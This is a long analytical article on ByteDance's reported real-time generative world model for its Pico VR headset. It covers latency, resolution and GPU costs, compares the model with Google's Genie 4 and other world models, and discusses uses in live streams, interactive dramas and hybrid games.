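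A generated world could use such a copy as well. *MoVerse* (2026) extends a single picture into a panorama, turns the panorama into Gaussians and uses a video model to generate the final frames from them. It runs at 8 frames a second on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. If ByteDance sent the Gaussians to the headset, people could lean and walk a little without waiting for the cloud. But the headset would need more processing power, which weakens Bloomberg's argument that cloud generation makes headsets cheaper.

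Touching the cup is harder still, because correcting an old picture can't show an event that the model hasn't generated yet. The headset itself could draw the wearer's hand almost without delay. But with a total delay of 118 milliseconds, a hand moving at one metre a second would pass 12 centimetres into the cup before the cup reacted. If the model generated the hand too, the hand and cup would meet in the picture, but the wearer would see the hand lag behind its real position.

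People can cope with long delays when they move slowly. Xie and colleagues gave 11 people eight seconds to push a button, open a jar or turn a steering wheel in scenes their model generated. Despite a delay of 1.4 seconds, participants succeeded 71% of the time, though they rated their control over the hands at just 4.2 out of 7. When the model followed only their head movements and a written description of the task, the success rate was 3%. Such delays could be acceptable in a puzzle or a slow drama, but not in a sword fight.

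Reprojection also doesn't make objects in the scene move more smoothly. A ball crossing the view at 60 degrees a second jumps 3 degrees, or 120 pixels, with every generated frame, however often the display refreshes. 字母榜 judged 20 frames a second to be at best free of stuttering, but not smooth.

Wi-Fi can also delay messages from the headset, so the server has to work from an old pose. *Towards Reliable Cloud VR over Wi-Fi 7* counts frames made from old poses as a separate measure of quality, because the average delay can be acceptable even when individual frames go wrong.

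### 133 times as many pixels

The Space Pro has 3,840 by 3,552 pixels for each eye, so refreshing both displays 90 times a second takes about 2.46 billion pixels a second. Bloomberg gave no resolution for the reported model, but 720p (1,280 by 720 pixels) is a reasonable assumption, since both ByteDance's 2025 model and Vidu S2 can stream at that size. At 20 frames a second, that is 18.4 million pixels a second, so the headset shows about 133 times as many.

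The model has to make up only part of the difference. Reprojection handles the factor of 4.5 that comes from the refresh rate. The second eye adds a factor of 2, but the system can calculate its view from the first using depth, as *You Only Render Once* does for conventional graphics and Vidu S2 does for generated video. The remaining factor of 14.8 is the difference in pixel count between one 720p picture and one of the headset's displays.

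There is no equally good trick for low resolution. An image 1,280 pixels wide, spread over a 134-degree view, has fewer than 10 pixels per degree, less than a quarter of what the Space Pro can show. The kitchen would look soft, and the wearer couldn't read the label on a jar. Vidu S2's developers say that headsets need higher resolution and lower delay than flat screens because the picture fills so much of the wearer's view.

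A second model that enlarges the picture would help. Vidu S2 generates video at low resolution, then sharpens it to 720p in a single extra step. A model could also concentrate detail where the wearer is looking, since the Space Pro tracks the eyes. With a delay of a tenth of a second, however, the eyes would often move to a new spot before the sharper picture arrived. Both techniques would also use some of the 50 milliseconds available for each frame, or need more chips.

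### What an hour costs

The cost of serving one person for an hour follows from three numbers:

cost per viewer-hour = (price per GPU-hour × GPUs per stream) ÷ viewers sharing the stream

Assuming each GPU (a graphics processor such as the H100) costs $2 an hour and each stream needs eight, serving a single player costs $16 an hour. If 1,000 people watch the same stream, the cost is 1.6 cents per person per hour.

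Renting an H100 costs more than that in late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that customers were paying $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53. ByteDance's 2025 model needed eight H100s for 720p video at 24 frames a second, and one for a picture about a third of that size.

| Setup | One player, per hour | 1,000 viewers, each per hour |
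|---|---|---|
| Eight GPUs at an assumed $2 | $16.00 | 1.6 cents |
| Eight H100s at $2.74 | $21.92 | 2.2 cents |
| Eight H100s at $3.53 | $28.24 | 2.8 cents |
| One H100 at $2.74 (smaller picture) | $2.74 | 0.3 cents |

Newer chips are faster but cost more. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts Nvidia's B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November. At that price, a B200 would have to replace about three and a half H100s before it made a stream cheaper. This comparison is rough because the B200 and H100 prices come from different weeks and different measures.

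Better software could save much more. Zhang and colleagues sped their model up from 4.5 to 83 frames a second on the same card by cutting generation to one step and rewriting much of the code that runs the model. At 20 frames a second, one such card could in principle serve four players, though each would wait longer while the card worked for the others. Their model runs at 480p and leaves the rules and layout of the world to a game engine, so ByteDance couldn't expect the same saving for a model that also handles the rules and layout.

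The formula leaves out the cost of idle GPUs, network traffic and staff. A service needs enough GPUs for its busiest evening hours, and if half of them are idle on average, the GPU cost of each hour of play doubles. ByteDance owns many of its chips and may pay less than the rental price, but a GPU serving a player can't also run Doubao or serve a paying Volcano Engine customer.

Cloud generation only moves the cost from the headset to the data centre, as 字母榜 pointed out. Suppose a simpler processor makes a headset $200 cheaper. At $21.92 an hour, a player would use up that saving in about nine hours. With one H100 per player, the saving would last 73 hours, or only a few months of regular use.

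Ordinary generated video has an advantage here because ByteDance can generate a clip once and show it to everyone. Vidu S2's developers say that demand for computing grows with the number of users when each one needs a separate live stream, whereas a clip that 100 people watch needs only a hundredth as much computing per viewer. They present this growth in demand as a sign of a huge market, but it also means a huge computing bill. ByteDance could reduce that bill for an interactive world by letting many people share one stream, though most of them would then have little or no control.

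### Has ByteDance got the chips?

At eight H100s per player, 10,000 people playing at once would need 80,000 H100s. Running them around the clock at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $1.9 billion a year. ByteDance can afford that as an experiment. It made a net profit of $20 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Information's *ByteDance’s First-Half Profit Drops to $20 Billion, Weighed Down by AI Spending*. But profit fell by a single-digit percentage even though revenue grew by around 30%, because the company was already spending so much more on AI. And 10,000 players would be a tiny audience for the owner of Douyin. Serving a million would take 8 million H100s, which isn't feasible, so ByteDance would first need a far more efficient model.

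*ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026) reported in May that ByteDance had increased its planned capital spending for the year by at least a quarter, partly because memory had become more expensive. Some of the increase therefore pays for higher prices rather than extra computing power. ByteDance's loan of almost $30 billion gives it more money to spend. 字母榜 reports that the loan is unsecured, that nearly 30 banks took part, and that it is almost three times as large as the company's previous big foreign loan, from 2024.

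Money may limit ByteDance less than access to chips. On 2 December, the day of the Space Pro launch, AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026) reported, citing four people, that the three companies were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. New US restrictions threaten their supply of Nvidia chips. ByteDance had already begun to shift. Feng reported in May that a larger share of its spending would go to domestic chips, both to reduce political risk and to follow the Chinese government's wishes.

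Chinese chips can run video models, but switching to them would probably slow ByteDance down. Much of the speed that Zhang and colleagues gained came from code written for Nvidia's hardware, and engineers would have to do similar work for each new type of chip. A slower chip makes a chatbot's answer take a little longer, but an interactive world must produce every frame within 50 milliseconds, so ByteDance would have to use more chips per player or lower the picture quality.

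Renting Nvidia chips abroad would help with training, which can happen anywhere, but less with serving players in China. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a data centre 4,000 kilometres away adds at least 40 milliseconds to every round trip, nearly the 50 milliseconds that one frame lasts at the reported speed. ByteDance would need its fastest chips close to its players, but US restrictions make those chips the hardest to get.

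## How does ByteDance's work compare with other world models?

The closest comparison is Google's Genie 4. Bloomberg likened ByteDance's reported model to the Genie line, and Wu Yonghui set the previous version, Genie 3, as Seed's yardstick for 2026. Genie 4 is now on sale, while nobody outside ByteDance is known to have tried the reported model. The ByteDance model's reported frame rate is slightly lower than Genie 4's. Its reported latency looks much lower too, but the two figures probably measure different things.

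### Three generations of Genie

The first Genie, from 2024, generated two-dimensional worlds. Genie 2 followed in December of that year. According to Google DeepMind (2024), it turns a single picture into a 3D environment that a person or an AI agent can play with a keyboard and mouse. DeepMind presented it mainly as a place to train and test AI agents. 字母榜 adds that Genie 2 could redraw parts of a scene that had gone out of view.

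Google previewed Genie 3 in August 2025. NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* describes it as the first general world model to respond in real time at 720p and 24 frames a second. Its worlds stay consistent for minutes at most, and users can type changes while they explore. Only selected testers had access until 29 January 2026, when Google opened it to American subscribers of its AI Ultra plan (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026, *Project Genie*).

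### What Genie 4 adds

Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 (28 October in Beijing), at first giving access only to selected testers. Its resolution and frame rate are the same as Genie 3's, and the progress is mostly in what can happen inside a world. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) lists the main additions as sound, more advanced physics, natural human movement and steering by Google's Gemini models.

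A user starts with a written description, a picture or both. While the world runs, they can type instructions that change the weather, move the camera or add a character. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* recommends keeping these instructions simple.

A model that predicts only the next frame has no plan for a sequence of events, so Google uses Gemini 3.8 Flash to split events into steps and check the generated pictures. Suppose the user in the kitchen types that a cat should jump onto the table and knock over the cup. This takes four steps in order: the cat comes in, jumps, lands and hits the cup. If the user picks up the cup before the cat gets there, Gemini revises the remaining steps, according to *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026). Gemini also keeps guiding the scene between instructions, so the world doesn't stop.

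ByteDance's October demonstration included similar changes, such as the spoon that appeared on request. Genie 4 takes about one to two seconds to respond to a typed change, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌向开发者开放世界模型Genie 4* (2026), which cites a Google guide for developers. There is no such figure for how long the spoon took to appear.

Genie 4 is the first Genie model with sound. It generates footsteps, wind and crowd noise to match the picture, and its characters can talk to the user. But developers can't feed it live audio or video, so an app would have to turn the user's speech into text first. Bloomberg described ByteDance's model as responding to a headset wearer's voice and movements. If it can take both as direct input, it would offer something Genie 4 lacks.

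Google is also trying Genie 4 in robotics. In one experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes a detailed plan for a task and passes each step to Genie 4 as a caption while the scene runs. ByteDance has divided this work between a robot group and a games group. 字母榜 still considers Genie 4 mainly an entertainment model and contrasts it with Nvidia's Cosmos, which produces simulations and training data for robots, self-driving cars and industrial cameras. Self-driving car developers need examples of rare events, such as extreme weather in heavy traffic, that would be expensive or dangerous to stage on a real road.

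### Two minutes at most

Google DeepMind warns that details and objects in Genie 4 can change or disappear. This becomes more noticeable the longer a world runs, after several complicated edits, and when the user moves around. For example, a cup may be missing when the user returns to a kitchen. 凤凰网 reports that Genie 4 works from a moving window of recent frames and doesn't build a lasting 3D scene. Users can't return to a world after the session ends.

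Google's figures for how long a world lasts differ. Google DeepMind says it supports "around a minute" of continuous interaction, while Gangwar reported at the launch that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as in Genie 3. The two figures are compatible, because according to the developer instructions, every session ends at 120 seconds and the best results come in the first 45 to 90.

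Genie 3 now allows longer sessions than its successor, Genie 4. In November Google extended them to three minutes in Project Genie, its app for exploring generated worlds. But a time limit is partly a business decision, because every extra second uses more computing power. Genie 3's longer sessions don't mean that it keeps track of a cup better than Genie 4 does.

The evidence on physics is mixed. Google DeepMind promotes Genie 4's colliding objects and flowing water, and doesn't list physics among the model's limitations. 字母榜 counts complex physics among the unsolved problems. Google's list gives some support to that view, because it includes objects that don't persist, which is a failure of physics as well as memory, and difficulty with several characters interacting with each other and their surroundings.

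Google also admits weaknesses in sound and in depicting real places. Text is often legible only if the user included it in the opening description. Developers would have to plan for that in a game that relies on signs or written clues.

### Six dollars a minute

Google opened Genie 4 to eligible AI Ultra subscribers on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, *Genie 4 is now available*, 2026). Developers got access a day later, according to Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026).

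The developer version has a public price. Google charges $17.50 per million tokens, the units in which it bills for the model's output, and counts 240 tokens for each frame. At 24 frames a second, the price is

240 × 24 × $17.50 ÷ 1,000,000 ≈ $0.10 per second

or about $6.05 a minute. An hour, made up of at least 30 separate sessions, would cost $363. Renting eight H100s for an hour costs about $22 to $28 at the prices given earlier. Google's price also has to pay for sound, Gemini's supervision, idle chips and any profit, so it doesn't reveal what Genie 4 costs to run. But a company that paid this price would use up a $200 saving on a headset in 33 minutes.

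凤凰网 reports that Google limits even developers in the highest of its three paid tiers to ten sessions at once. That is enough to test an idea, but a popular game would need thousands. Google may be short of computing power or may want to limit an experimental product. Developers also have to end each session explicitly, because Google keeps generating and charging after a user closes the browser window.

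ByteDance has given no price for its model. If it wants people to spend an evening in a generated world, it will need a much cheaper service than this one.

### Is 0.05 seconds faster than Genie 4?

Genie 4 takes 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to respond to a key press over a fast connection. The reported figure for ByteDance's model is 0.05 seconds, between a tenth and a quarter of that time.

But Google's figure covers all the time between the key press and the changed picture, including network delay, while Bloomberg's may cover only the time to generate one frame. Genie 4 produces a frame every 0.042 seconds on average, so if Google had advertised that interval, Genie 4 would appear to be the faster model.

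With the illustrative network and display times used earlier, the reported model would have a total delay of about 0.12 seconds, still shorter than Genie 4's but by a smaller margin. That estimate assumes a nearby data centre and a model that never falls behind, whereas Google's range is for a service that developers can already use.

The table compares the reported model with the two latest Genie models and with AAPT, the system ByteDance's researchers described in 2025.

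| | Reported model | AAPT | Genie 3 | Genie 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output type** | Interactive video | Interactive video | Interactive video | Interactive video |
| **Resolution** | Unknown | 736 × 416 on one H100; 720p on eight | 720p | 720p |
| **Frames per second** | 20 (reported, not measured) | About 24 | 24 | 24 |
| **Latency** | About 0.05 seconds (reported, not measured) | 0.16–0.17 seconds, generation only | Unknown | 0.2–0.5 seconds after a key press |
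| **Session length** | Unknown | One minute | Up to three minutes in Project Genie | Up to two minutes |
| **Memory** | Unknown | Last five seconds of frames; half that at 720p | Consistent for minutes at most | Moving window of unknown length |
| **Sound** | Unknown | None | None | Effects and speech, in stereo |
| **Access** | No release reported | Research paper | AI Ultra subscribers | AI Ultra subscribers and developers |

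The headset is a more important difference than the four frames a second, which matter little on a flat screen. A headset needs a much wider view and a separate image for each eye, but Genie 4 produces only a 16:9 widescreen picture, and developers can't change its shape or frame rate.

Genie 4's delay would also be a problem in a headset. Someone turning their head at 100 degrees a second would turn 20 to 50 degrees before a picture based on the new direction arrived. Reprojection could compensate for the delay only if each picture extended that far beyond the wearer's view. A world that runs comfortably on a Pico would therefore be a real advance over what Google now sells, even at 20 frames a second.

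Google may be moving in that direction. Its November update to Genie 3 added 360-degree panoramas and the ability to link several worlds, which resembles the door to outer space in the October demonstration. A panorama would suit a headset, but it doesn't provide depth by itself.

### Competition closer to home

Genie 4 is unlikely to take Chinese users from ByteDance soon. Google serves it only from American data centres, and control becomes noticeably jerky when the network's round-trip delay exceeds 150 milliseconds. Beijing is about 9,500 kilometres from California. Light in optical fibre needs at least 95 milliseconds for the round trip, and real cables take longer routes. Google also doesn't offer its Gemini services in mainland China.

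ByteDance's rivals there include Tencent, Alibaba and the video company PixVerse. Alibaba has a world model called HappyOyster, and PixVerse has one for games. Tencent has released its Hunyuan 3D world model 2.0 openly. This puts a different kind of pressure on ByteDance, because a studio can run an open model on its own computers and adapt it to its own games, whereas a customer of a closed cloud service depends on the owner's prices and limits.

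Frame rate is also a poor basis for comparing ByteDance's model with one that produces a 3D scene, because the viewer's device determines the scene's frame rate. A fair comparison would cover how long the scene takes to make, how much of it can move, and whether a character in it can do something its creator didn't prepare. World Labs, whose latest work includes a model called Atlas, has similar reasons not to compete on frame rate, since it argues that world models should produce more than convincing pictures.

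### Ten per cent behind what?

In early 2026, ByteDance's world model reportedly performed about 10% behind the world's best overall in the company's internal tests. 字母榜, which repeats the claim, doesn't name the test or the leading model. The leader could plausibly be Genie 3, since ByteDance's managers chose to measure their model against it.

An overall score can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the test gives equal weight to picture quality, movement, response to commands, physics and consistency. If the leading model scores 100 on all five, and ByteDance's scores 50 on consistency and 100 on the rest, ByteDance's average is 90. That is only 10% behind, even though its worlds don't stay consistent when the user turns around. A model that scores 90 on everything has the same average but would be much more pleasant to use.

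How much a 10% gap matters also depends on what the score measures. If it measured frame rate, a model 10% behind Genie 3 would produce 21.6 frames a second instead of 24, and few players would notice. If it measured the share of commands carried out correctly, the leading model might score 95% and ByteDance's 85.5%, so ByteDance's would fail almost three times as often.

"About 10%" could also mean ten percentage points. If the best model scored 50 out of 100, a ten-point gap would put ByteDance's model at 40, while a 10% gap would put it at 45.

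Companies have less reason to flatter themselves in internal tests than in advertisements, so the claim that ByteDance was behind is believable. But its engineers may have chosen tasks they were already working on, which would make the gap look smaller than it was. The comparison also predates the releases of ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and Google's Genie 4, and no later figure has come out.

### Testing a kitchen

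Tests of interactive worlds mainly measure whether the world responds correctly to actions, whether it stays the same when the user returns, and whether events are physically plausible. A world with high picture quality can still fail on all three.

To test how the model responds to an action, an evaluator can tell it to turn the camera 30 degrees to the left, then use software such as Depth Anything 3 to estimate how far the camera turned in the generated video. If the estimate is 24 degrees, the turn was 6 degrees too small. The evaluator can also record how long the turn took to begin, since even an accurate turn is of little use if it starts half a second late.

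An action such as pushing a cup is harder to check because no single number describes the right result. Xie and colleagues instead gave people tasks and counted how many they completed. The count shows whether a world is usable, but it also depends on the participants' patience and skill.

To test consistency, the evaluator turns the camera away, waits, turns it back and compares the pictures from before and after. AAPT can use frames from the last five seconds, so a three-second wait would not reveal its main weakness. The evaluator should also vary the wait, because a model might keep a room intact for 20 seconds but not for 40.

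Simply comparing pixels can be misleading here because some things should change while the user looks away, such as the steam above a pan or the time on a clock. The evaluator therefore has to decide what should stay the same. A model can also score well on consistency by failing to turn when commanded, since a camera that never moves always shows the same room. Consistency scores therefore mean little unless the evaluator also checks how the model responds to actions.

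Physical plausibility sometimes allows an exact test. A cup that slides off a table 75 centimetres high should reach the floor after

t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 0.75 ÷ 9.81) ≈ 0.39 seconds

where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity in metres per second squared. That is about eight frames at 20 frames a second. If the generated cup takes 16 frames, it is falling far too slowly, even if every picture looks real. The evaluator needs to know the height of the table, however, and a generated kitchen doesn't come with measurements. Other faults, such as a cup that passes through the table, are easy for a person to recognise but harder to express as a formula.

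The best score on Apple-π, the physics test mentioned earlier, was 0.473 in July 2026. That result predates Genie 4, and Seedance 2.5 came out only at the end of that month, so the score is a weak guide to how well the newest models perform.

In an interactive world, the outcome also has to depend on what the user does, so good physics in a finished clip isn't enough. A model making a clip can produce any believable outcome for the cup, and its training data may have included many falling cups. In an interactive world, a gentle push should leave the cup on the table, a harder one should send it over the edge, and a miss should do nothing. To test this, an evaluator would have to start from the same kitchen several times and change only the push.

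## What would live streams, dramas and games need from it?

Live streams are probably the easiest of the three reported uses for ByteDance to support, because one generated world can entertain a whole audience. In a drama, the characters and plot have to stay coherent when the viewer intervenes. A game needs exact rules and scores, which a video generator doesn't keep track of by itself, so ByteDance would almost certainly have to pair the model with conventional software.

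### A host in a haunted house

Suppose a Douyin host spends an evening exploring a generated haunted house. The host steers and talks while 1,000 viewers type requests. One wants a ghost behind the door, and another wants the lights on. The model generates one version of the house, and Douyin sends the same video to everyone. This costs about 2 cents per viewer per hour at the GPU prices given earlier.

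This is close to what Tim did in the October demonstration, but a stream can last for hours, whereas Genie 4 ends every session after two minutes. A host could work around such a limit by playing short rounds, each in a new house. The host also has to appear in the picture. Software can paste a camera image of the host over the generated house, but a ghost can't grab the host's sleeve unless the model also receives the host's movements.

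If one in 50 of a stream's 1,000 viewers types a request each minute, the host gets 20 requests a minute, and many will contradict each other. If each change takes 15 seconds to play out, the host can fit in only four a minute. The host could choose them, the viewers could vote, or whoever sends the most expensive gift could decide. Viewers already buy virtual gifts for hosts, so selling changes to the world is an obvious business, but it invites abuse. In 2025 Douyin penalised more than 470,000 hosts for improperly encouraging gifts, according to 李 (2026), in *576家国有院团入驻抖音！直播间成优质文化消费现场*.

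Viewers also see the house late. If the broadcast takes four seconds to reach them and typing takes another six, a warning about a ghost comes ten seconds late, after the ghost has already struck. A latency of 0.05 seconds therefore matters to the host but makes little difference to the audience. Votes on what happens next would work better for viewers than commands that need good timing.

The same delay helps with unplanned content, because it gives Douyin a few seconds to stop a picture before anyone sees it. A filter can block an offensive request, but a harmless request can still produce an unacceptable picture, and the host won't know until it appears. Douyin's moderation system already analyses the pictures, sound and text of a live stream together. The company puts its accuracy at over 90%, but on a platform of this size it could still make many mistakes.

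ByteDance's Douyin has more than 1 billion monthly users (凤凰网科技, *QuestMobile：抖音APP月活跃用户规模超10亿，领跑短视频行业*, 2026). China's live-streaming and short-video performance industry took in 221 billion yuan (more than US$30 billion) in 2025 (邵, *2025年我国网络表演行业市场整体营收达2213.6亿元*, 2026). That was only 4.1% more than the year before, so platforms have a reason to look for new formats.

One recent success is the group stream, in which several performers put on a choreographed show and respond to viewers as it runs. By June 2026, 57 state-run performing companies were regularly holding group streams on Douyin. Their roughly 16,000 streams had drawn 320 million views, or about 20,000 each. Many of those views may have lasted only seconds, and the viewers came to see trained dancers. The figures indicate that people like shows they can influence, but not that they would watch a generated house.

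Other developers are aiming at the same use. *Visko Orbis 1.0* (2026) describes a model for live streams and interactive stories that accepts new instructions while it runs. The model generates video at 832 by 480 pixels, and further software enlarges it to 4K at 24 frames a second, using several GPUs. Such an expensive setup makes more sense for one stream with a large audience than for one player.

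### A contract the heroine shouldn't sign

Suppose the heroine of a short drama is about to sign a contract that would make her lose the family business. The viewer enters the scene as a servant and tells her that her uncle forged the contract. The model would need to show her refusing to sign and her uncle getting angry. Ten episodes later, she should still know about the forgery.

The heroine also has to keep the same face and voice, since viewers may follow her through dozens of episodes. 李 reported in September that Seedance 2.5 accepts up to 50 reference items, such as pictures and clips. ByteDance could use them to keep her appearance consistent, but a faster model trained from Seedance might follow them less closely.

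The plot is harder because some of what matters isn't in the picture. A heroine who knows about the forgery looks the same as one who doesn't until she reacts. In *State World Models*, Zhang, Chan and colleagues at Tsinghua University (2026) tested how well video models handle such hidden facts. They wrote 50 pairs of cases with the same first picture and action but one different hidden fact. For example, a player tries to open a locked chest, once with the key and once without. A model passes only if the chest opens in the first clip and stays shut in the second.

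When the prompt included the hidden fact and the rule, the best of 11 models got both endings right in 32% of pairs. MiniMax-H3, one of the 11, improved from 32% to 64% when the prompt also stated how the clip should end. It reached 92% when a program applied the rule and wrote the model detailed instructions.

The gap was even wider in a stricter test, which also required that the wrong ending never appear in either clip. MiniMax-H3 passed 4% of pairs when given the ending and 90% with the program's help. The stricter test is the better guide for drama, because a scene would be ruined if the heroine signed and then appeared not to have signed. An AI model judged all the clips and may have misread some, but such errors are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

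The Tsinghua researchers also ran a dating story for 29 turns while the program tracked affection, mood and relationship status. The system generates a clip of a few seconds for each turn. That pace could suit a drama in which the viewer makes a choice and then watches what happens. Such a drama wouldn't need real-time video at 20 frames a second, so ByteDance could build it with an ordinary clip generator.

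A studio could also prepare the branches in advance. If a story has ten choices between two options and its branches never rejoin, it needs 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 scenes. If the branches rejoin after every choice, it needs only 20, and all viewers can share them. But viewers soon notice when their choices change nothing. Letting them say whatever they like avoids this, but then nobody can prepare the scenes in advance, and each viewer needs separately generated ones.

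The short-drama market earns too little per viewer to pay for much of that. China had more than 800 million short-drama users in September 2026, and the market passed 100 billion yuan in 2025, according to *微短剧市场规模突破千亿 迈入“苔花标”规范发展新阶段* (马, 2026). That comes to roughly US$1.40 per user per month. One hour of generation on a single rented H100, at $2.74, would use up about two months of revenue from one user. ByteDance would have to charge extra for open-ended conversation with the characters or limit it to a few minutes at important moments.

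ByteDance could test this on a large audience. Its short-drama app Hongguo reached 368 million monthly users in the first half of 2026, up 73.7% in a year, as 凤凰网科技 reported. In May, users of short-drama apps spent an average of 26.9 hours on them and opened them 125.6 times, according to 杨 (2026), in *QuestMobile 2026年短剧营销行业报告*. That is about 13 minutes per visit, so an interactive scene wouldn't need to stay consistent for hours.

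Those hours are evidence of demand for stories that viewers only have to watch. People who watch for 13 minutes on the way home may not want to talk to the characters. Even the immersive dramas in Pico's launch catalogue only let viewers look around, so they won't show whether people want to change the plot.

### Who reached the cup first?

If two players race across the generated kitchen to score a point by grabbing a cup, the game has to determine who grabbed it first, add the point and save the score for when they return the next day. Both players also need to see the same result from their own positions.

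*From Pixels to States* (2026) calls this kind of information the game state, a set of explicit values such as health, stamina and equipment that the game updates according to its rules. A model that keeps no such values can draw a scoreboard with a 3 on it, but may not change the 3 to a 4 when a player scores the next point.

Saving a game is a problem for the same reason. A conventional game can store its state in a small file and restore it exactly, but a picture generator could save only what was still in its memory.

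With two players, the model has to generate two views, and one might show the cup in the first player's hand while the other shows it on the table. *MultiGen* (2026) addresses this by storing the map and the players' positions in a memory outside the video model, so that every view is based on the same facts. Fair play also requires an outside record, because video models start from random noise and the same push could tip the cup over for one player and not for the other. Players in a ranked match would object to that, though it may not matter to someone exploring alone.

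### A program for the rules, a model for the picture

In a hybrid game, a conventional program determines what happens and the video model only draws it. The Chinese company Skywork AI took this approach with Matrix-Game 4.0, the system that Zhang and colleagues sped up to 83 frames a second. When a player fires at an oil barrel, the game engine checks whether the shot hits and updates the barrel's state. It then draws a crude version of the scene, with plain boxes for buildings and figures made of blocks. The video model turns this drawing into a detailed picture, using a written description of what the boxes represent and of the barrel exploding. The engine can also save the game and keep the score in the usual way.

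Players can change the rules by asking an AI coding agent. The Skywork team used one to add a shield that breaks after enough damage, a time trial with penalties for collisions, and a chase in which the player must stay close to another car for five seconds. The agent doesn't have to work on every frame. *Video Generation Meets Agent Harness* (2026) describes a similar system in which the agent writes the rules and the program then runs them without the agent.

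Matrix-Game 4.0's delay of 112 milliseconds is unusually short for a hybrid. In Skywork's comparison, four similar systems have delays of about half a second to ten seconds, all on data-centre chips and mostly at higher resolution. A driving game is already unpleasant with a half-second delay, so only Matrix-Game 4.0 comes close to what an action game needs.

Skywork's model is fast but narrowly trained. Skywork trains a separate model for each game, using between 290 and 643 hours of paired footage that shows the same scenes as crude shapes and as finished graphics, so someone has to build a good-looking version of the game world before the model can learn to draw it. In October, by contrast, ByteDance showed a new world being generated from a sentence. Skywork's published tests of picture stability last only 40 seconds, and consistent views for several players are still future work. Skywork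 plans a preview on the game shop Steam, where ordinary players could judge the result.

Researchers at Tencent tried a looser hybrid without a game engine. *GameDirector* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes fights against a powerful enemy in which a program tracks each fighter's health and decides which attacks are allowed. Every quarter of a second, a small neural network checks the latest frames for hits and passes the result to the program.

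In one-minute fights, GameDirector followed rules such as "a fighter with no health left stays dead" at least 98.5% of the time, according to two AI judges. Four versions without the outside program did so between 21% and 34% of the time. GameDirector runs at about 17 frames a second at 480p, a little slower than the speed reported for ByteDance's model.

Fights can still be unfair despite the 98.5% figure, because the network that detects hits was right in 90.5% of quarter-second intervals in the game used for that test. At 240 intervals a minute, that would mean about 23 mistakes a minute, and the program would deduct health for hits that never happened. Matrix-Game 4.0 avoids this because its engine determines whether a hit landed before the model draws anything.

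Even then, the picture can conflict with the rules. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) gives the example of a video model that draws a door where the engine has a wall. The player runs for the door and hits the wall, and the game seems broken although its rules worked correctly. A late picture can also mislead the player by showing an enemy where the engine no longer has one.

ByteDance already has many of the parts for a hybrid, including Seed3D 2.0 for the rooms and Seedance 2.5 for the finished picture, though Seedance 2.5 doesn't work in real time. A hybrid would also be easier to run for a large audience than a model that has to remember everything, because the program's records are small and exact.

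The Chinese company PixVerse, a competitor of ByteDance, launched a hybrid system called PixVerse Game outside China on 20 July 2026, according to 董 (2026), in *爱诗科技，实时视频模型在杀进互娱赛场*. One part maintains the rules, resources and victory conditions, another generates live video, and an AI agent between them interprets what the player wants. The same rules can then run in a fantasy kingdom or a ruined city without artists redrawing everything.

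董 also describes three young women who used PixVerse's tools to make a trailer for a romance game in three weeks. The heroine travels between worlds and meets a different love interest in each, which would normally require far more artwork than three people could produce. The trailer got more than 10,000 likes, and many commenters said they were looking forward to the game. This is a good sign for the idea, particularly since many players dislike AI-made content. But the commenters had only seen a trailer, and the article is very favourable to PixVerse. It gives no figures for how many people play PixVerse's games or return to them.

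### When anyone can make a world

字母榜 argues that once worlds are easy to generate, the scarce skill is knowing which ones are worth generating. An endless haunted house, for example, is dull if it contains nothing worth finding. Somebody still has to decide what the visitor wants, who stands in the way and when the ghost appears.

Short dramas have already gone through something like this. Producers released 490,000 from January to September 2026, compared with 33,000 in all of 2025, according to 央广网's *中国微短剧正成为第四大全球性视听产品新业态* (2026). AI made more than 90% of the titles released in the first eight months. Yet 杨 reports that viewing is concentrating on the most popular titles. The five most watched new dramas from January to May together had about 2 billion plays.

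The regulator had also taken down 68,000 dramas by mid-September, about twice as many as came out in 2025. AI titles made up more than 90% of the content it acted against, but they also made up more than 90% of new releases, so this doesn't mean that AI dramas break the rules more often than others. The takedowns do show how much poor material a platform has to sort through when dramas become cheap to make.

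字母榜 also suggests that ByteDance's existing creators, tools and recommendation system could supply good worlds. Some creators could become "world-model designers", who set up the characters and rules and then adjust them in response to what visitors do.

ByteDance has experience recruiting people to a new format. Douyin offers state-run performing companies a guaranteed income of up to 18,000 yuan (roughly US$2,600) a month each to join group streams, according to 中华网's *抖音发起“大戏上团播”计划，《只此青绿》等剧场大戏首登直播间* (2026). The companies also keep all their revenue from the streams, and Douyin sends them viewers and helps with staging. The same amount would pay for about four hours of generation a day on eight rented H100s, so a similar scheme for world designers would cost ByteDance at least twice as much if it also covered their computing.

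Guo Tao, the investor whom 李 interviewed, doubts that ByteDance can simply move its short-video ecosystem into three-dimensional space. Making videos and designing worlds take different skills, because a film-maker decides where the audience looks, while a world designer has to prepare for visitors who ignore the main event and explore elsewhere. Game designers have done this for decades, and coding agents could let them test ideas without a large team, so ByteDance may find its best world designers among them rather than among Douyin's video makers.

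Recommending worlds would also be more expensive than recommending videos. Douyin can test a new video by showing it to 1,000 people at almost no cost. Giving each of 1,000 people ten minutes in a generated world would cost about $460, even with only one H100 per person. Doing that for 490,000 worlds would cost more than $220 million. ByteDance could save most of this by first showing people a recording of someone else's visit and generating a world only for those who choose to enter.

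## Can this help ByteDance challenge Meta and Apple in VR?

Cloud generation probably won't let ByteDance undercut Meta and Apple soon. The headset Pico launched in December costs more than anything in Meta's range and does its everyday computing locally. ByteDance has a better chance of attracting buyers with cheaper content. It also faces less competition than it did a few years ago, but only because Meta and Apple both cut back on headsets when too few people bought them.

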